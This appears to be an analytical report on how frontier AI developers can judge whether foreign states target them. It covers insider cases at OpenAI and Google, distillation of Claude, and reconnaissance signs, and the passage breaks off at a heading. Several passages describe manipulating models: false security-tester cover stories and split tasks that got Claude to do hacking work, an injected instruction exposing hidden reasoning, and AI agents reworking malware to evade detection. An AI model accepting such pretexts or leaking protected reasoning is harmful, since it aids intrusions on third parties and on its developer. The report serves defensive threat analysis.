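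OpenAI fired Alfozan and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That statement doesn't address conversations in an executive conference room, where, according to the Department of Justice, meetings often covered proprietary research, product plans and dealings with the government. A working recorder would have captured OpenAI's plans and perhaps some of its algorithmic insights. Someone could then have carried it out of the building in a pocket, bypassing every control on how fast data can leave the network.

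#### Later developments in court

Arguments over whether to jail Alfozan before trial have revealed more about his links to Saudi Arabia than the complaint did. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that Alex Tse, a magistrate judge in San Francisco, ordered him held on 19 October after finding a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which relays reporting by *WIRED*, prosecutors alleged that Alfozan had exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026. They alleged that the royal was recruiting him for a job on a planned AI initiative in Saudi Arabia and told him in May that the country needed him more than the United States did. Prosecutors also said that the Saudi consulate had offered to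 work with a bail bonds firm to help fund his release.

On 24 November the same judge released Alfozan on a $1 million bond. AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that he was to pay $500,000 himself, while three long-standing friends guaranteed the rest. The judge cited insufficient evidence that Alfozan had been spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

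The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that the defendant was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered Saudi agent. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation was complete. They asked the court on 25 November to revoke his release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that they were due to argue the request at a hearing on 3 December. They cited his extensive communications with Saudi officials as a reason he might flee.

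#### How far the Saudi connection goes

If prosecutors describe the messages accurately, someone close to the Saudi government wanted Alfozan's skills. This is open recruitment, and it fits rather badly with the idea that he was already a Saudi agent. An intelligence service with an agent a few doors from OpenAI's executives would normally want him to stay there, but the royal was asking him to come home. Still, a person who expects to leave for a new job has a reason to collect what would be useful in it.

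The consulate's offer is also weak evidence. Consulates often help citizens arrested abroad, and the Saudi government might want Alfozan back whether he had worked for it or merely embarrassed it. Saudi money was directly relevant to Judge Tse's decision about whether Alfozan would turn up for trial, but it does little to show who wanted the recordings.

The alleged methods do not suggest much professional support. A state's technical service could have supplied a finished recorder, so its agent would not have needed a chatbot's help to build one. It would probably also have taught him not to leave a spare recorder in a bag with his wallet. But poor methods do not rule out state involvement, as with SweetSpecter's unsophisticated malware, because a service may accept help from an amateur it has not trained.

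On the public evidence, the case should only slightly raise OpenAI's estimate of how likely it is to be a priority target, but it should sharply raise the company's estimate of what one employee can do. The alleged questions about rooms and calendars are an early sign that is almost impossible to recognize in advance, because engineers look up meeting rooms every day. The queries became suspicious only after somebody found the device, though they might have seemed suspicious earlier if the company had compared them with footage of the same engineer outside a room he had no reason to enter.

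### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the data centres where the company trains its models. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, evidence at his trial showed that he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. He did not take a model, and someone with the files would still have needed chips, money and engineers, but they would have known much more about how to combine them.

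Ding began copying the files at about the same time as he received a job offer. Around June 2022, he was in talks to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own AI company in China and acting as its chief executive, while still employed by Google. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Late that year he applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, writing that he would help China reach international standards in computing infrastructure. In December 2023 he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer, and he resigned less than two weeks later.

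Google could have seen some of this. When prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, they alleged that he had pasted text from company files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which made the copying harder to detect. They also alleged that a colleague had scanned his badge at a Google building while he was in China, so that he seemed to be at work. A developer could catch the badge scanning by comparing door records with the places its employees log in from. But Google's security team had no view of his pitches to investors or his application in Shanghai.

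The public learned of the theft much later than it happened:

| Date | Event | Months since copying began |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Ding starts to copy files | 0 |
| April 2023 | The main period of copying ends | 11 |
| December 2023 | Ding downloads the files to his own computer | 19 |
| March 2024 | A grand jury indicts him | 22 |
| February 2025 | Prosecutors expand the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage | 33 |
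| January 2026 | A jury convicts him on all fourteen counts | 44 |
| August 2026 | The judge throws out the espionage convictions | 51 |

At the rate of progress between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms would halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance almost three times in 22 months. Another developer that had waited those 22 months for the indictment before tightening its rules on copying would have been protecting a later generation of secrets. Waiting for the verdict would have taken twice as long.

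#### Why the espionage convictions fell

Ding was the first person convicted of economic espionage involving AI. After the verdict, a senior FBI official said he had stolen the secrets on behalf of China's government. Seven months later, on 20 August, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the economic espionage verdict. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found insufficient evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria left the seven convictions for theft of trade secrets in place.

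MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that the trial produced no sign that the people Ding worked with in China had government ties or that Ding meant to hand secrets to an official. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

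Prosecutors had relied on the talent plan, on Ding's praise for national AI policy in his presentations, and on evidence that he hoped to work with two government-controlled entities. An entrepreneur seeking money in Shanghai would have done all of this for his own benefit. These facts are nearly as likely if Ding was simply starting a business as if he was trying to serve the state, so a developer should give them little weight.

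Even the original verdict would not have shown that Chinese intelligence had chosen Google as a target. Before the trial, Ding argued that the charge of economic espionage could not apply to him because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Courthouse News reports that Chhabria rejected the argument because the statute contains no such requirement. Prosecutors had to prove that Ding meant to benefit a government or knew that he would, but not that the government had asked him for anything or had heard of him.

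The US government has continued to act against Ding's business contacts, announcing sanctions on five Chinese entities on 19 October 2026. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them as the company Ding founded in Shanghai, a start-up investor called MiraclePlus, and three funds or companies connected with MiraclePlus. The sanctions law covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets, so the State Department did not need to find that Chinese officials had directed the theft. Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

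That leaves a theft by an employee who wanted to found a company. The employee fits RAND's description of an OC3 insider, and one such insider was enough to take detailed knowledge of some of the world's most valuable computing systems. But any company with secrets that valuable, and employees who could sell them, should expect such a theft eventually, so this one is weak evidence of where Google ranks among a foreign government's targets.

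### Nvidia and Palantir

Constantin groups the OpenAI device with two other affairs that have people in Silicon Valley talking about espionage. One involves the chip maker Nvidia. In the other, a Russian is charged with stalking employees of Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to customers including armed forces and intelligence agencies.

Neither Nvidia nor Palantir mainly trains frontier models, and a foreign service could target either company for reasons unrelated to language models. Nvidia's chip designs are valuable, and so is information about where its chips go while the United States restricts their export. Palantir's employees know about its government customers, and a hostile state might also want to frighten them. These examples are a reasonable reminder that foreign states may be interested in people at American technology companies, but it would be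 a mistake to use them to raise the estimated likelihood that a particular AI developer has become a priority target.

Nvidia knows what its largest customers have ordered and when they expect delivery, so anyone with a source there could indirectly learn something about a developer's plans. The developer's security team would see no trace of this.

### What court records can establish

Courts are good at establishing what someone did. Ding's lawyers had an eleven-day trial in which to challenge the evidence that he copied the files, and they then asked the judge to set aside the whole verdict. The judge threw out half of the convictions but upheld those for theft. Few other public sources on espionage against AI developers have withstood such scrutiny. Alfozan's lawyers have not yet challenged the footage and the recorders before a jury, so the account of his acts is less well established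 for now.

Court records are much weaker evidence of who was behind an act than of the act itself. Prosecutors choose charges that they can prove, and neither the charge against Alfozan nor the theft charges against Ding require proof of a foreign sponsor. A government that learned of a sponsor from an intercepted phone call might also prefer not to mention it in open court, because proving it would reveal how the call was intercepted. So the lack of a proven state link in a court file is only modest evidence that there was none.

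A criminal court also requires more certainty than a security team does. If there were a 40 percent chance that a foreign service had recruited an engineer, a jury would have to acquit him of working for it, but his employer would have to take the possibility very seriously. Chhabria's ruling means that prosecutors failed to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt. A developer may still think such intent somewhat likely, but should think it less likely than in January, when the main public account of the evidence came from the prosecution.

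How fast a case moves depends mostly on how soon somebody notices. OpenAI found the recorder about two days after it was installed, and the accusation was public within about two weeks. Ding's case took 22 months to reach an indictment. The slowest was the economic espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, which the Justice Department brought in 2011 and dropped for good in July 2026, according to *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* by the American law firm Sidley. The firm remarks that a criminal court is often the hardest place to get a result.

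The cases that reach court are also unrepresentative. The company has to notice the theft and report it, and the authorities have to arrest the suspect before he leaves the country. A well-trained agent is less likely to be noticed, reported or caught in time than a careless thief. Companies may settle some cases quietly, with a dismissal and a lawyer's letter, and an employee who gave in to pressure and then resigned may never attract attention.

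A developer therefore cannot use the number of prosecutions to measure how many attempts were made against it, and should not wait for a prosecution before acting. Its own records are usually older and more detailed than an indictment. Ding began his uploads to a Google service almost two years before a grand jury indicted him.

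## State-linked accounts and distillation reported by developers

Some of a developer's most useful records are of foreign hackers and rival laboratories using its models as customers, because the developer can see what they type. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish threat reports about accounts they have banned and who they think was behind them. Foreign governments come up often in these reports, but in most cases they are attacking someone other than the developer.

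### How developers make their threat reports

A threat report starts from the data a developer holds on each account: the prompts and answers, the email address and payment method the customer gave, and the IP address and time of each request. Investigators use this data to work out which accounts belong together. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), for example, describes a group of accounts that shared payment methods, behaved identically and sent synchronized requests.

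It can be hard to tell who runs such accounts. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that produced comments and cartoons attacking American technology policy. The users wrote in Simplified Chinese, connected through services that hide a user's location, and repeatedly used terms from China's public security system. OpenAI concluded that they probably came from China and supported the Communist Party's interests, but could not determine which institution they worked for.

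Several unrelated people may use the same account. People in countries where Anthropic does not sell access to Claude often use proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell the access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account that had drafted a grant application for a state-associated disease laboratory. The account belonged to a reseller, and more than a dozen unrelated customers were using it.

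Each developer also sees only part of an operation. Anthropic's investigators can follow hackers only while they use Claude. Google has a wider view because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes unidentified hackers who used Gemini to look for particular email accounts and soon afterwards sent phishing emails to all of them.

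The company then decides which cases to publish. Anthropic's September report covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and the company warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. Such a selection can't show how often foreign states use Claude, or whether they use it more than last year. Anthropic's review of 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions gives some idea of typical activity. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

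Developers also have their own interests in these stories. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) described a Google threat report as a self-assessment that frames the company as "the victim and the hero". Anthropic supports American export controls on advanced chips and argued in February that its findings strengthened the case for them. The developers' figures may still be right, but outsiders cannot inspect the logs behind them.

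### Using a model against others

Google divided its May 2026 report into "AI as a Tool" and "AI as a Target", and a developer needs to make the same distinction when it reads its own logs. If a state group uses Claude to break into a ministry, the ministry is the target, and Anthropic becomes a target only when somebody tries to take its capabilities or secrets.

The best-known case involving state-linked accounts began in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several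 countries.

The hackers got Claude to cooperate by pretending to work for security firms that were testing defences. They also split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude then did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, such as scanning networks, writing code to exploit the flaws it found, and sorting stolen data. In one example, the operators spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving work that had taken Claude one to four hours. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The company took ten days to map the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

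The case shows that a capable group found Claude useful, but it is very weak evidence that anyone wanted Anthropic's secrets. Anthropic did not name the technology companies on the list. If one of them was an AI developer, the case would be an indicator for that developer. Anthropic also did not explain why it believed the Chinese state was behind the group, or publish technical details that other companies could compare with their own records.

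In its September 2026 report, Anthropic gave more detail about GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation. It said its attribution was consistent with public reporting that linked the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. At least one operator spoke Russian. The evidence also included the choice of targets, so the attribution is partly circular, like the case against TA419. But Microsoft had independently described one of the group's methods in July, hijacking hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices.

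The group planned or carried out operations against more than 20 organisations. Most were government ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, concentrated in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group used Claude at every stage, from listing phishing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote and retested the malware until the product no longer detected it. Anthropic takes this as a reason to stop using an attack's sophistication to judge who is behind it.

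When the group wanted drone manufacturers' technology, it copied all the email in the mailboxes of at least two component makers and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days working out how the system was built, who supplied its parts and what the manufacturer planned to release next. The drone companies had good reason to think that Russian intelligence had singled them out. Anthropic described nothing of this kind aimed at itself, and its position was closer to that of a supplier.

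### What a service learns by using a model

An intelligence service learns something about a developer by using its model. GTG-1002's operators learned which cover story Claude would accept and roughly how long they could work before Anthropic noticed. State-linked groups also learn how to get accounts and replace them. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that one Chinese-linked group had tried a script that automatically registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Another used software that pools accounts from Gemini, Claude and OpenAI.

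Any persistent fraudster can become this familiar with a product and the team that polices it, and that familiarity would not help anyone find the servers that hold the model weights. The pooled accounts also suggest that the second group did not much mind whose model it used, but an intelligence service with a special interest in one developer probably would.

Dependence on a model is a better reason for concern. An intelligence service that uses Claude for most of its hacking relies on a foreign company that can read its prompts and cut it off at any time. A stolen copy would remove both problems, so heavy use could give the service a new motive for theft. That motive is strong only if the model is well ahead of the open models that the service could download for free and run on its own computers. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes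 a consultant who used Claude to build a phone surveillance system. Anthropic believes he was working with Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned him.

Account data would be much stronger evidence if hackers used a model to study the developer itself. Google's analysts have seen hackers ask for the organisational structure of particular departments in large companies. They also saw a North Korean group research technical job roles and salaries at major cybersecurity and defence companies. A request for the names and managers of everyone who trains Claude would be evidence that Anthropic in particular is a target. The hackers might well send that request to Gemini, though, and then only Google would have the evidence. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other laboratories, and this gap is a good reason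 to share the subjects of suspicious research as well.

A group can also attack the developer whose model it uses, as SweetSpecter apparently did when it phished OpenAI's staff and used ChatGPT accounts. A developer can find such overlaps only if the team that bans accounts compares records with the team that handles phishing.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Distillation belongs to the second kind of case, because the person using the model wants the developer's own capabilities. Helen Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, explained the technique to American senators in April. She said that developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

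On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it described further campaigns by seven companies:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Approximate daily average in the September period |
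|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | |
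| SenseTime | Not named | No count | |

The totals are hard to compare because the periods differ. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek was sending requests more than three times as fast. At that rate, it would have matched its February total in just over four hours. Some of the growth since February may also come from better detection, since Anthropic strengthened its distillation-detection software during the year.

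In February, the three companies mainly wanted Claude's coding, its use of software tools and its ability to reason through long tasks. By the summer, most of the campaigns targeted the reasoning Claude writes out before it answers, which a rival can use to train its own model. Anthropic normally shows customers only a summary of this reasoning, but Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write it into the answer. Alibaba used the results to train three versions of its Qwen model. At its peak, it sent nearly 3 million requests in a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

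Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, showed its users Claude's answers as if its own model had written them, and kept at least some of the answers for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect what its customers and the models wrote.

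#### How Anthropic noticed

Anthropic became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all concerned with one narrow skill, although a single such request would have looked harmless. It then used IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases reports from other companies to identify the organisations responsible. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched data from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way and could compare its timing with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

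Anthropic says it has high confidence in these attributions, but separating one company's traffic from another's is difficult because the proxy services have many customers. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts Alibaba had been using, Alibaba switched to a second pool, and some accounts in that pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

The forwarded requests could more seriously mislead anyone looking for signs of state interest. One user, whom Anthropic believes had links to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of one man and asked for an analysis of the man's behaviour. The user thought he was using Moonshot's Kimi model, but Moonshot had forwarded his request to Claude. DeepSeek similarly forwarded requests from someone handling data from a Russian defence agency, including valid passwords for a government database. An investigator who found these requests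 in Claude's logs might reasonably conclude that the Chinese military and a Russian agency had chosen to use Claude, when neither user knew that Claude was involved.

DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about similar accusations from OpenAI in February, according to The News. The Next Web reports that Beijing rejected the claims made in a related American intelligence advisory.

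### What OpenAI and Google reported

OpenAI made those accusations in a letter to a House of Representatives committee on 12 February. Like Anthropic, it blamed people at a named company. It said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees finding ways round its access restrictions, including through third-party services that hid where requests came from, and that the employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically.

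Google reported on distillation the same day and blamed private companies and researchers around the world, without naming any. In its main example, somebody sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to reproduce its reasoning in languages other than English. Google detected the attempt while it was happening and acted to protect the reasoning. The number of prompts was far smaller than Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, but Google was describing a single attack, so the difference is weak evidence of which developer's models are more in demand.

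OpenAI's June case study also describes a network of apparently fake X accounts that, starting in late 2025, claimed ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. OpenAI judged that it was probably part of the same network that posted the cartoons about American technology policy. The posts about stolen data attracted almost no attention. OpenAI compared them with earlier Chinese campaigns against foreign rare-earth mining companies, which competed with an industry that Beijing considered strategic. If OpenAI is right, the posts are evidence that someone aligned with the Chinese government wanted to damage OpenAI in particular, but a propaganda team could run such a campaign without any intelligence service wanting the company's secrets.

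In February, Google's analysts reported seeing no direct attacks on frontier models by state-backed hackers. By September, they were reporting that state-sponsored groups and extortionists had increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models between April and June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. The targets included both AI developers and organisations that use AI. These attacks are better evidence of rising state interest than even widespread use of Gemini by hackers to write phishing emails.

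The state-backed example, however, was the Chinese group UNC6508, which targeted AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America. The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (2026) adds that the group also sought information on defence intelligence and military strategy in the Indo-Pacific. AI was one of several interests, and the example does not show that the group had singled out a frontier developer. Google's November findings were again largely about hackers using AI as a tool. DiMolfetta's *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (2026) describes Chinese and North Korean hackers using AI platforms to analyse stolen information, impersonate recruiters and spread through networks.

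### Whether distillation is an intelligence sign

A company that sells a weaker model has a commercial reason to distil a better one, whatever its government thinks. Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) calls the practice "a type of corporate espionage". Toner notes that the American developers treated it as a breach of their terms of service, and Fortune (2026) questioned where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. All three leading American developers have reported distillation. A frontier developer should therefore expect it about as often whether or not the developer is a priority target, so its likelihood ratio is close to one.

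The companies involved have links to the Chinese state. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, and American officials who say that DeepSeek has willingly supported military and intelligence operations. These links are reasons to worry about where Claude's abilities will end up, but they are not evidence that an intelligence service ordered anyone to collect them. The forwarded requests are slight evidence against such an order, since a service supervising Moonshot's campaign would be very unlikely to have let the company send military surveillance footage to an American firm.

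Distillation may still reveal demand. A company that runs thousands of fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's reasoning evidently thinks it cannot build anything as good on its own soon enough, if at all. Its requests amount to a list of what it lacks. Chinese companies could pass such a list to officials, much as Soviet ministries sent theirs to the VPK, and officials could then ask an intelligence service to obtain what is on it. Nothing in Anthropic's reports shows that this has happened.

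Distillation could instead make theft less necessary. Google's analysts observed that people who wanted a company's technology used to have to break in, but customers can now copy some of a model's abilities through ordinary access. An intelligence service has little reason to risk exposing a rare software flaw or a well-placed agent to get what a private company can collect with fake accounts. If this is right, a large and successful distillation campaign would make an attempt to steal the same abilities a little less likely.

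Toner told the senators that distillation cannot steal a whole model, and that weights remain the most important thing for a developer to protect. Distillation mostly supplies training data, which lets a rival speed up or skip parts of its own work. The rival still needs chips, engineers and a training process. Distillation also reveals very little about how Anthropic trained Claude, so a rival that wants those research insights would have as much reason as before to steal them.

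Distillation also doesn't work on a model that outsiders cannot use. In September, Anthropic said it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which was available to the general public. A government that wanted those models would have to steal them or wait. Rivals have less reason to steal from a developer when they can copy its older models cheaply, but this protection weakens the longer the developer keeps its best models to itself.

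Better defences against distillation could have a similar effect. Anthropic now encrypts Claude's reasoning and can require suspicious customers to prove who they are. When Zhipu tried to extract the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's best publicly available model, the model's safeguards hindered the attempt, so Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. Switching will remain easy for as long as some developer's defences lag behind. If every developer had strong defences, rivals would have to do more of their own research or find another way to obtain someone else's. A developer that shuts out a large distiller should record the date and compare it with its records of phishing and recruitment approaches, because a rise in approaches to the relevant research team soon afterwards could mean that somebody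 has changed methods.

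## Reconnaissance and intrusion against infrastructure and suppliers

Anyone who wants a developer's weights or research, and not just its model's answers, has to get into the computers of the developer or one of its suppliers. Attackers usually begin with reconnaissance, finding out what systems the developer runs, who maintains them and which outside companies have access. Some of this activity appears in the developer's logs, but most of what appears there would be present even if no intelligence service were interested, because criminals look for ways into every large technology company.

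### Six technical signs, ranked

Attackers scan a company by sending automated requests to its servers to see which ones answer and what software they run. Criminals and security researchers constantly scan almost the whole internet. Criminals also register lookalike domains, web addresses that resemble a famous company's, mostly for phishing. Login attempts on staff accounts are often password spraying, in which the attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts.

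Three other signs can be more telling: interest in data centre sites, the compromise of a supplier, and the use of a zero-day (a previously unknown software flaw). The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest in a typical case. This order is a judgement, since nobody has measured how strong each kind of evidence is.

| Sign | How specific to one developer | Cost to the attacker | What would make it stronger evidence |
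|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning of public servers | Hardly at all | Almost nothing | Requests for a system whose name the developer has never published |
| Lookalike domains | They use its name, but criminals copy every famous name | A few dollars each | A copy of a sign-in page that only staff use |
| Login attempts on staff accounts | Low if the attacker is trying hundreds of companies | Very little | Attempts on one research team only, or with correct passwords |
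| Interest in data-centre sites | High if the developer is the main tenant | Little from a distance, a lot on the premises | Someone renting space or taking a job in the building |
| Compromise of a supplier | Depends on how many other customers the supplier has | Moderate to high, but spread over all the victims | An intruder who takes only one customer's data |
| Use of a zero-day | Depends on how many others the attacker uses it against | High, because each use may expose the flaw | No sign of the same flaw in attacks on anyone else |

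The details in the last column can matter more than the type of sign. If someone enters a researcher's correct password but fails the second authentication check, they may have bought the password from a criminal who stole thousands, which would be weak evidence of targeting. If the same thing happens to four people who work on one unreleased model, somebody has probably gone looking for their passwords.

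### Why a costly method is better evidence

Suppose an intelligence service wants to read the email of 500 companies. It can try common passwords at all 500, so a company that notices the attempts learns only that it is on a long list. If the service also has a zero-day that it expects to use about five times before a defender notices, it will presumably use it on the companies it cares about most. A company that catches that attack is probably one of the top few targets. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever an attacker has to ration a method.

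The relevant measure is an attack's cost per victim. An attacker who expects the software's maker to fix a flaw soon may use it on thousands of companies at once, before it becomes worthless. Criminals can also afford some expensive methods. RAND's experts thought that leading intelligence services could readily find and exploit individual zero-days even in a standard operation, so one zero-day is better evidence of a capable attacker than of a top-priority operation. Several new zero-days in attacks on the same developer would be much stronger evidence of a top-priority operation.

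Some attacks on hardware are expensive and aimed at a specific target. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, describes attackers who tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before they are installed. To do this to one developer's equipment, an attacker would need to know which shipment was going to which building, so finding tampered equipment would be strong evidence that the developer had been targeted. Other attackers measure a machine's electromagnetic emissions or power use to work out secrets such as encryption keys. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against attacks that measure emissions, and its secret designs make it hard for outside researchers to study.

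AI is making the apparent effort behind an intrusion a less reliable sign of the target's priority, because what looks like months of skilled work may have taken one operator a few days. After the GTG-1002 operation, Anthropic warned that AI agents can do the work of whole teams of experienced hackers, SecurityWeek reported. In December 2026, American officials said that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to break into several government agencies, including sensitive CIA and FBI networks. According to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, Artex lets its users attack several organisations in rapid succession.

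AI has made clever attack software easier to write, but it has done much less to reduce the risks of sending a person into a building or exposing a well-placed agent. A developer judging whether it has become a priority target should now give less weight to how clever an attacker's software is and more to the risks the attacker has taken.

### Interest in data-centre sites

Many companies rent racks in shared data centres. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Sara Shah and Feldman, 2026) notes that American and Chinese companies often lease space in the same building. An attacker can rent space as a customer, then plant a spying device near the target's machines or alter the hardware. A developer could ask its landlord to report new tenants in neighbouring racks. But nearly all of them will be ordinary businesses, so a new neighbour is weak evidence of targeting unless it has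 a hidden owner or shows no sign of using the space it pays for.

Late deliveries are an even weaker sign. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes a prediction that deliveries of Chinese-made generators and transformers will become mysteriously slower as China diverts the equipment to its own data centres. Ordinary shortages cause the same delays. Even a deliberate delay would show only that China wanted the equipment or wanted to slow American construction, and it would affect the whole sector.

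In April 2026, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps released a video threatening to destroy OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi if the United States carried out threatened attacks on Iranian civilian infrastructure. The video included a satellite view and night-vision footage. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that the Corps had not singled out the site by name before. The threat was specific to OpenAI and gave it good reason to worry about the people and machines there. But it does not show that the Corps wanted OpenAI's models, because the Corps was looking for something valuable and American to threaten.

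### CrowdStrike's figures for the technology sector

On 9 June 2026 the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike (2026) published a report on attacks against the technology sector from April 2025 to March 2026. The company attributed more than 58 percent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions to groups linked to China. Five of these groups attacked technology companies more often than companies in any other sector. They include three that CrowdStrike calls Warp Panda, Sunrise Panda and Murky Panda.

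According to the trade publication TechInformed, the sector covers computer hardware, IT services and consulting, semiconductors, and software. Frontier developers are a tiny part of it. China accounted for 58.5 percent of the intrusions, North Korea for 22 percent, Iran for 14.6 percent and Russia for 4.9 percent. These percentages are consistent with a total as small as 41 intrusions, 24 of them Chinese, or one many times larger.

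CrowdStrike left Famous Chollima, a group of North Korean IT workers with false identities, out of this breakdown because its many operations would have skewed the figures. The group accounted for 47 percent of state-sponsored "interactive" intrusions, in which a person works by hand inside the victim's network. CrowdStrike describes China's 58 percent as a share of "targeted" intrusions in its report, but as a share of "interactive" ones on its podcast page. If the 47 and 58 percent figures refer to the same kind of intrusion, including Famous Chollima would reduce China's share to about 31 percent.

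CrowdStrike, which sells protection against these attacks, headlined its press release "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build". In its blog post, CrowdStrike is more cautious, inferring from China's wish for technological self-sufficiency that AI capabilities are "likely" a high-value target. Two of its three Chinese examples do little to support even this claim. Sunrise Panda mostly targeted email systems in East and Southeast Asia that might carry government messages, while Murky Panda used password spraying against more than 340 organisations, mainly American, in several sectors. Warp Panda is more worrying for an AI developer because it repeatedly exploited flaws at North American technology companies and then kept its access.

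The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that China opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law. CrowdStrike's attributions may still be right. They give every technology company some reason to expect Chinese attention, but they don't show that any one developer is a higher priority than the others.

According to the same report, criminals were behind 65 percent of hands-on intrusions in the sector, and brokers advertised stolen access to 277 technology companies. When a security team first finds an intruder and has not yet looked at the details, the intruder is therefore more likely to be a criminal than a spy.

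### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

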